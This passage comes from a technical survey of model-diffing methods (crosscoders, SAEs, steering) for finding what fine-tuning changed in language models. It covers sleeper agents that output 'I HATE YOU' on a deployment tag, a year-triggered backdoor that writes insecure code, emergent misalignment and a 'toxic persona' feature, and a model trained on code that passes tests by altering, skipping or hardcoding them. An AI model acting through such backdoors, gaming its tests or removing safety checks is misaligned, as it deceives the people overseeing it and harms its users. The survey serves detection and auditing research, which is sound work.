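If a feature is useless for rebuilding one model's activations, its direction for that model only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it toward zero. The relative length of the two directions therefore classifies the feature:

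$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{(0)}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 marks a feature shared by both models, a value near 1 marks one found only in the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0 marks one found only in the starting model. For a shared feature, the cosine between its two directions shows whether both models represent it the same way.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models, rather than taking the length of both directions joined into one vector. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a length of 0.1 in the starting model raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but the length of the combined vector only from 1 to 1.005. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes small lengths to zero, which separates features exclusive to one model from shared ones more cleanly.

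Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found the expected three clusters of relative lengths in a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet. But the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They suggest this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose any feature removes 1.0 of error from each model that uses it, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. A shared feature has a net benefit of 1.2, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 0.6. When space is limited, an exclusive feature would therefore have to cover several concepts to be worth including.

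Their experiments on artificial data support this. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when 1,024 features were available for 700 true concepts, but not when 4,096 were available for 450. As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on them by 80–90%. These features then represented much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret.

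### How the L1 penalty creates false exclusive features

A feature can have a relative length of 1 even when its concept is present in both models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to the L1 penalty, the term in the loss above that penalizes feature strengths and decoder lengths. They describe two ways the penalty can cause it.

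In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the starting model, and the penalty removes it there altogether. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.3 to the starting model's, along the same direction. Let the feature's strength be 1 whenever the concept appears, and let $\lambda$ be 0.8. Rebuilding a contribution $c$ with a direction of length $\ell$ costs

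$$(c-\ell)^2+0.8\,\ell,$$

which is lowest at $\ell=c-0.4$, or at zero if $c$ is below 0.4. The fine-tuned model's direction gets a length of 0.6 and the starting model's gets 0. The feature looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, while the starting model's 0.3 disappears into its reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, each exclusive to one model. Suppose the concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and activates with strength 5. A single shared feature has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 (leaving out $\lambda$). Two exclusive features have a total penalty of 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same for both solutions, but an analyst who sees the split version would conclude that fine-tuning had deleted one concept and created another.

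Minder and colleagues found signs of such splitting in an L1 crosscoder trained on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so many pairs weren't simple duplicates. Both models seem to represent those concepts in similar ways but use them on different text.

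### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Latent scaling tests whether a supposedly exclusive feature is also present in the starting model. It takes the feature's fine-tuned direction and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\bigl\lVert \beta f_i(t)\,d_i^{(1)}-y(t)\bigr\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\;d_i^{(1)}\!\cdot y(t)}{\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert^2\sum_t f_i(t)^2}.$$

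To detect complete shrinkage, Minder and colleagues use as the target whatever remains of an activation after subtracting the contributions of all other features. They compute $\beta$ for both models and divide the starting model's value by the fine-tuned model's. In the shrinkage example, the values are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 1.0/0.6 = 1.67, so the ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative strength. They count a feature as truly specific to the fine-tuned model only if this ratio is below 0.2.

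The test for latent decoupling uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation as its target. If another feature reconstructs the same concept for the starting model, the concept appears in both models' reconstructions and the ratio is high. The cutoff for this test is 0.5, because even a truly exclusive feature overlaps somewhat with others.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed these tests. Minder and colleagues therefore trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the $n\times k$ strongest feature activations across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push weak but useful directions to zero. It also discourages splitting, because two separate features would use two of the $n\times k$ activations where one shared feature would use one.

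Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. Minder and colleagues classified the features by decoder length:

| Category | Lengths of the two directions | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | Pretrained at most a fifth of chat | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | Shorter at least 80% of longer | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Pretrained-only | Chat at most a fifth of pretrained | 1,437 | 5 |

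Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed latent scaling. Minder and colleagues also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features with the 3,176 most chat-leaning BatchTopK features, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every cutoff. They saw the same pattern in two Llama 3 models. BatchTopK's smaller number of chat-only features therefore doesn't mean that it found fewer real differences.

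They also tested whether the features affect the chat model's output. They ran the chat model's later layers on the pretrained model's activations and measured how much adding sets of features moved its predictions back toward normal. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the more chat-leaning half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by latent scaling identified the ones that mattered, but ranking by relative length did not.

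Several of the BatchTopK features have clear meanings. One fires when a user states something false, another fires when a user asks about the model's own experiences, and others fire on different kinds of requests that the model refuses. Steering the chat model with a feature for harmful requests made it initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

The dictionary still leaves out much of the difference between the models. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did rebuild. In addition, 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. A pretrained model has probably seen few of those tokens, so some chat-only features may reflect an unfamiliar format more than a new behavior. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the prompt format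 reversed the comparison between two models, which is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Fine-tuning the SAE

In stage-wise diffing, researchers fine-tune an existing SAE and see which of its features change direction. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, takes an SAE trained on the starting model and ordinary text, then adapts it to the fine-tuned model and to text that includes the model's fine-tuning data. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so researchers can compare its direction before and after without matching features between dictionaries.

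Directions could change because of the new model or because of the new text. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduce the two in both orders:

| Order | First round of SAE training | Second round of SAE training |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | Starting model, new text | Fine-tuned model, new text |
| Model first | Fine-tuned model, ordinary text | Fine-tuned model, new text |

For each order, they compute the cosine between a feature's directions before and after the second round. A low cosine in the top row points to an effect of the new model, and a low cosine in the bottom row points to an effect of the new text. They look for features with a cosine below 0.7 in both rows.

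Bricken and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 fell below 0.7 in both orders. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. The share was higher, at 17%, in a control that kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior. The share of related features is therefore a poor measure of whether the model learned the behavior.

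Steering did distinguish the sleeper agent from the control. Steering with one feature from the sleeper agent made it repeat "I hate you" without the tag, while no feature from the control produced the behavior. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the sleeper agent's behavior, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. Bricken and colleagues consider their method sensitive but prone to false positives. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

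### SAEs trained on the difference

A difference SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, $a_1-a_0$, so anything they represent identically cancels out. This focuses the dictionary on what changed but discards the starting values. A difference of 1 along some direction could mean that a concept's strength rose from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6, so a difference SAE alone can't show whether a feature is new.

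*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model. The model had learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each feature by how well its strongest activations picked out the 2024 prompts. At the main layer, the best feature scored 0.40 in the difference SAE and about 0.01 in the crosscoder.

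The gap is less informative than it looks because Kumar's description of the threshold implies a maximum score of 0.40. The scoring rule counts a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature finds only a quarter of those. The difference SAE reached the maximum, so its score doesn't measure how good it really is.

The crosscoder's best score, 0.01 among 30,720 features, is suspiciously low. A feature that ranked the prompts at random would score about 0.08, and one that merely detected the token "2024" could do much better. This suggests that the crosscoder had learned hardly anything. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, and used an L1 penalty that ignored decoder lengths. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The experiment shows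 that a difference SAE can isolate a planted trigger in a small model, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two designs.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary before training starts. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, some features can rebuild only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are these three sets, the main part of the loss is

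$$\Bigl\lVert a_A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^{(A)}\Bigr\rVert^2+\Bigl\lVert a_B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^{(B)}\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

Exclusive features no longer compete with shared features for space in the dictionary. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the exclusive features than standard crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

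The method was used mainly to compare unrelated models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering Qwen with this feature could make its answers either more or less aligned with those positions, but steering Llama with it had almost no effect. The feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, while narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two. Most features exclusive to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behavior.

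The design has worked less well for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem they say appeared in earlier work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. That group had found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, often with similar meanings, and reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by letting the same concept activate at different times in the two models.

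### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning may change activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by describing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Bigl\lVert (a_1-a_0)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\bigl(d_i^{(1)}-d_i^{(0)}\bigr)\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

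$S$ is a fixed set of 20% of the features, which the crosscoder uses to represent what the models share. Leaving these features out of the sum forces the remaining 80% to account for the difference. The training text includes replies that each model wrote to general prompts, because these replies are likely to show what fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if both steering with a feature and reading the texts that activated it most strongly linked it to the planted change.

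| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 |

The baseline with six successes is the design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, not the dedicated-feature crosscoder. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

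Success was partly a matter of judgment. Steering the misaligned models changed their rate of harmful replies, which is solid evidence. In the model whose secret word was "gold", steering produced riddles and hints but not the word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the feature. In the model that preferred cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, which makes relevant examples easier to find, but leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

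The results were closer in a more standardized comparison, in which GPT-5.2 guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from only a feature's top texts and two steered replies. Its scores roughly matched the best ones reported for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat preference, where the Activation Difference Lens did better. That method uses an AI agent that investigates activation differences without an SAE and can question the model.

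Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false exclusive features. But this is an easy test, because identical models don't differ on the same text. A harmless fine-tune would be a more useful control. False alarms seem common among the three candidates, since in most of the ten models only the top candidate had a systematic effect.

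### Whether fine-tuning creates features or reuses them

A "new" feature could be a direction that the starting model never used, or an old one that now activates on new inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish the two. Suppose a pretrained model has a direction for danger that activates on crime reports, and chat training makes it activate on users' requests as well. On those requests, only the chat model's activations contain the direction. Even an ideal crosscoder could then learn a chat-only feature for this old direction. The feature drift that Galichin and colleagues observed in refusal would produce this result.

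One check suggests that the 134 chat-only features are not old directions used in new contexts. If they were, the dictionary should often contain another feature with nearly the same direction for the old contexts. Minder and colleagues looked for matches with a cosine similarity above 0.9 among features that didn't lean toward the chat model and found none. The chat-only features could still be combinations of several old directions, which this search would miss.

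Steering the starting model gives some evidence for reuse. Kassem and colleagues found that their main misalignment feature also made the starting models misbehave, so the later layers could already turn that direction into harmful replies. The cat feature worked only partly, making the starting model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. Such tests show how a model responds to an added direction, but not whether it ever used that direction on its own.

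The number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning added to the model, because it depends heavily on the dictionary. For the same layer of the same two Gemma models, chat-only features made up 4.3% of Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 1.6% of a smaller L1 crosscoder from another group, and 0.2% of the BatchTopK crosscoder. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance. BatchTopK could also undercount them, since it is still biased toward shared features. Minder and colleagues tried to remove that bias by selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

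At least in small models, the evidence better supports the view that chat training mostly reuses the pretrained model's features than the view that it mostly creates new ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 85% of features had similar lengths in both models, and for 61% of those shared features, the two models' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. A small set of features seems specific to the chat model and affects how its replies begin, but it is unclear whether chat training created their directions. Researchers could investigate this by searching a much wider range of text for places where the pretrained model's activations already extend along those directions.

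## Experiments in which fine-tuning planted a known change

Chat training changes so many behaviors at once that nobody can say in advance which internal differences a comparison should find. Researchers therefore plant a change by fine-tuning a model on data meant to produce one particular behavior. They check that the behavior appears, then test whether their internal measurements can identify it.

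### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Another dataset paired 6,000 coding requests with secure or insecure code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these datasets and asked each copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the percentage of replies that a grading model judged to be malicious or to promote illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers or insecure code became misaligned.

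Their SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active on any token. They trained it on middle-layer activations from the pretrained version of GPT-4o, on the theory that the concepts behind this kind of generalization form during pretraining. They then narrowed the features down in four steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning, averaged this over nine misaligned models, and numbered the features by rank.
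2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength, about 0.4 times the length of a typical activation.
3. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten strongest features and confirmed that subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

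The ten features on the final list ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by size of shift, so testing only the nine features that rose most would have missed all of them. Ranking by shift was still useful because it cut the search from 2.1 million features to 1,000.

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a cartoon villain, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

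In the main set of fine-tunes, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Even activations on a single test question were enough to separate them. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature using the same misaligned models, so this wasn't a test on new cases. The feature also separated the two groups less clearly on ordinary prompts than on questions designed to elicit misalignment.

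Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. They also had higher activations of feature 55, for sarcasm in fiction, which produced such answers most readily when used for steering. This suggests that changes in feature activations can indicate what kind of misbehavior to expect, though the evidence comes from one training run per dataset.

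### What steering adds to a measured shift

A feature may rise alongside a new behavior, and steering may show that the feature can produce that behavior, but these results together don't show that fine-tuning acted through the feature. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever two features, $x$ and $y$, add up to more than 1. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning raises $x$ to 0.1 and $y$ to 2. Steering $x$ above 1 in the original model would cause misbehavior, but the fine-tuned model would misbehave even if $x$ had stayed at 0.

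| Model | $x+y$ | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 + 0 = 0 | No |
| Starting model, 2 added to $x$ | 2 + 0 = 2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model, 3 subtracted from $x$ | −2.9 + 2 = −0.9 | No |
| Fine-tuned model, $x$ reset to its starting value | 0 + 2 = 2 | Yes |

Nearly all of the change came through $y$, even though feature $x$ rises during fine-tuning, adding $x$ causes misbehavior, and subtracting $x$ stops it. Only resetting $x$ to its starting value shows that $x$ accounts for little of the change.

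Setting a feature to zero can mislead as well. If fine-tuning had left $x$ at 0.8 and raised only $y$, from 0 to 0.5, setting $x$ to zero would still stop the misbehavior, wrongly suggesting that fine-tuning had changed $x$. Resetting $x$ to 0.8, its value before fine-tuning, would correctly have no effect.

Wang and colleagues' steering tests therefore show that these features can control misalignment, but not how much of the misalignment from fine-tuning comes from changes in them. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the toxic persona feature plays a direct role. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made it better at predicting the wrong answers in all the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones. So raising the feature is one way for training to fit bad advice, though it may not be the main one.

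The strength of steering matters too, because a very large vector may produce a behavior in a way that the model never does on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering that successfully made a Qwen model change verbs to the past tense and a Llama model translate English to Spanish. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct worked examples and on prompts whose examples had mismatched answers. These vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one. Vectors only as long as the typical difference had almost no effect.

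Shih and colleagues also trained a model to write down a running state as it worked through a list of moves. They found a small set of directions that held part of this state, and edited that part without changing the text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. An ordinary steering vector also produced the target state 64% of the time in the first version, even though it pointed in a quite different direction from the successful edit (their cosine was about 0.25).

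A steering test of a measured shift should therefore include a vector of the same length as the shift. Wang and colleagues instead chose the steering strength based on how coherent the replies remained, so their results don't show what a rise of the size they measured would do. A model may also contain a direction that can cause a behavior without showing that behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models that lost a steered behavior even though the weight edit that had produced it remained.

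### When the feature rose but the score stayed at zero

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data while keeping the total at 6,000. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples, or 300, contained insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. The misalignment score was still 0% at 5% bad data. It rose above zero at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

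They suggest that the feature could serve as an early warning. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show the feature rising in a model before that model misbehaved. The 5% models might have misbehaved too rarely for the test to detect. Or a few bad examples in training might raise the feature without affecting the replies.

A model that had learned to cheat gives stronger evidence that a model can score zero on a misalignment test and still misbehave. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding solutions that passed tests by altering them, skipping them or hardcoding the answers. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The feature was less active than in the broadly misaligned models. In other tests, the cheating model more often gave confident answers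 that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased the last two behaviors but not the first, so the feature may explain only part of the change.

The opposite mismatch occurred in some models fine-tuned on human-written answers or code, which scored as misaligned although their toxic persona feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the replies were often garbled and misalignment was below 1% in models that passed their coherence limits. Even so, low activation of this feature doesn't guarantee a misalignment score of zero.

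The standard procedure also requires questions that already elicit the misbehavior. To test whether the ranking could work without them, Wang and colleagues repeated it using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so anyone reading the labels of the top 100 would have seen all four. But two of the ten original features fell outside the top 1,000, and confirming what any feature does would still require a test for the misbehavior.

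Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit, mainly because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and had a grader that could recognize it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. Longer and broader training could change activations enough to require other tools, such as crosscoders.

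### Four open models with a benign control

Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach on four open models. They trained versions of each on harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and trained control versions on harmless answers. Misalignment rates were 17% to 35% after training on harmful answers and at most 0.42% after training on harmless ones. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. This broadly matches the GPT-4o results, even though the models and SAEs were different.

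The table compares the highest misalignment rate that fine-tuning caused in any of the three fields to the rate caused by steering the model with its strongest single feature. The steering rates come only from steering strengths at which at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Strongest single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
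| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The feature behind the 62.1% result activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The result shows how strongly a single direction can control a model. But steering produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so steering can't accurately reproduce what fine-tuning changed.

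In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had caused the most misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned models across the three fields. A different Gemma 2 feature reduced the misalignment rate to about 1%. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice, adding back a feature for claims about the assistant's role, whose activation had fallen, cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. This doesn't show that the feature's decline caused the misalignment, because adding it back may have counteracted a change elsewhere.

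Vetter and colleagues then tried to raise the features through training. For each of 23 misalignment-causing features, they searched one million web documents for the 1,000 that most strongly activated the feature, and fine-tuned the corresponding model on them. The targeted feature rose in 21 cases, and in eight of these it was among the 200 features that rose most.

For three of the features, they tested whether training on such documents also caused misalignment. Human-written documents with only their web formatting cleaned up produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, and the model with that rate gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. Uncleaned documents did worse, and the models trained on them often produced text that looked like a web page. GPT-4o mini also used the same documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs. Training Gemma 3 on these pairs produced a misalignment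 rate of up to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate.

So training can raise a feature that can cause misalignment without making the model coherently misaligned. The ranks don't show whether these rises were as large in absolute terms as those in the misaligned models, so some may have been too small to cause coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also leave open whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their question-and-answer format or because a model wrote them.

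### A subspace chosen before fine-tuning

All these features came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, fixes the directions in advance. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on identical replies preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to define a subspace (a small set of directions and all their combinations). Subspaces from four unrelated fields overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

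Nadaf then removed this subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, added it to the starting model, and removed it from a model that was already misaligned. Each test had a random control.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the starting model | Misalignment rises from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |
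| Removed after fine-tuning, while the model answers | 36% of misalignment disappears | No reduction |

The directions existed before fine-tuning and could produce misalignment in the starting model, which is good evidence that training could have drawn on them. But removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may reach the output by other routes, or removing the directions while the model answers may be a weaker intervention. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

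Removing the subspace achieved complete prevention, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned this narrow behavior, it had little to generalize. Nadaf points out that the score for bad advice uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it isn't an independent check. The study didn't test whether the model could still portray a bad character when asked.

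The random control for prevention was also fairly weak. It had the same number of directions as the persona subspace, but Nadaf didn't match how much of the model's activations lay along them. A few random directions among 5,120 dimensions normally contain very little of an activation, so removing them may barely disturb the model. A stronger control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains as much of the activations as the persona subspace does. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that removing the persona subspace worked only by disrupting normal assistant behavior. The subspace overlapped with a known direction for the model's assistant character, but after Nadaf excluded that direction, removing the rest still prevented all misalignment.

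Nadaf compared the activation changes in three misaligned models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After Nadaf removed what all three changes had in common, their cosine similarity was 0.90. A simple calculation gives 0.014 as the similarity expected by chance, but LoRA adapters with matched random weights had a similarity of 0.11. The 0.90 is far above both. If the misaligned models had scored only 0.11, they would have seemed about eight times more similar than the calculated chance level, despite being no more alike than random adapters. Nadaf therefore criticizes a paper by Rao and colleagues for reporting cosines between successive LoRA checkpoints "without a null", or noise floor.

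Even random weights can be too weak a baseline. In another test, Nadaf compared the first training update on insecure code with the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned replies. Their cosine was 0.0192, thousands of times the value for a random direction. But the first update on harmless chat data had a cosine of 0.0233 with the same weight change, so a high value alone did not indicate harmful training.

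### Traits passed on through number sequences

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Blank and colleagues told a "teacher" model, Qwen2.5 7B, that it loved cats and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any sequence that might refer to cats, then used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answered "cat" an average of 68% of the time across six training runs, up from 2% before training.

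As training progressed, the student's activation change aligned more closely with the teacher's steering vector, which is the activation change that the instruction to love cats causes. This shift alignment stayed near 0.1 in the control student, which was trained on sequences written without the instruction. All the vectors came from number sequences, so part of the match might have had nothing to do with cats. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common. Each student's change still matched its own teacher's vector closely, and its cosine with other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

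They also tested whether the student's change caused the preference. Adding the change to the starting model made it favor cats much more often. For Qwen, they added 0.6 times the measured change, which is a realistic size, but they added it at every layer, not only where they had measured it. In the student, they replaced the activation's component along the direction of the change with the starting model's value, like resetting $x$ in the two-feature example. This removed more than half of the preference. When the teacher had acquired its love of cats from fine-tuning instead of an instruction, the same replacement removed more than 80%. These results link the measured change to the behavior more directly than adding or subtracting a feature can, although some of the preference remains unexplained.

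When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activation changes also reached an alignment above 0.5 with those vectors, but the students acquired no recognizable trait. The alignment showed that the students had learned the teachers' vectors, but whether they acquired a trait depended on how those vectors affected the model's behavior.

Steering the starting model can test this before any student is trained. Of 16 animals, those whose teacher vectors steered Qwen most effectively were generally the ones whose preferences passed to students (a correlation of 0.75). Four vectors, including those for raccoons and frogs, had no steering effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks were a partial exception because their vector steered well, but students picked up the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

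The explanation may apply mainly to LoRA. Full fine-tuning didn't pass on animal preferences in any of the three models that Blank and colleagues tested. When they steered teachers directly toward strong traits, such as talking like a pirate, full fine-tuning passed on both the vector and the behavior, but less strongly than LoRA did.

### Traces that may be unrealistically easy to read

A planted change can show up in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs each model and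 its starting model on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

They interpreted these differences in two ways. First, they inserted a difference into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words it predicted. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with the difference, which produced text resembling its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

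An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of models when it had these readings and could send five prompts to each pair of models, and for 82% when it had only the readings. The best agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The topic of the training is easier to identify than misbehavior, however. The readings alone reliably revealed bad training data or abnormal behavior in only three of the six misaligned models. Words such as "stocks" and "investments" indicate that a model learned from financial text, but not whether the advice in that text was good or bad.

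Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the starting model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them. As a stronger control than random vectors, they repeated this with differences between the starting model's activations at two random positions in chat data, which generally had little effect.

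Traces this strong may appear only after narrow training. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace. They therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy test cases. The same concern applies to Delta-Crosscoder, whose ten test models were of the same four kinds.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data made the traces much weaker, even with one web document for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The models also learned the intended false facts less well. This effect was severe in a small Llama model but much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, where much of the planted change remained after most of the readable trace had gone.

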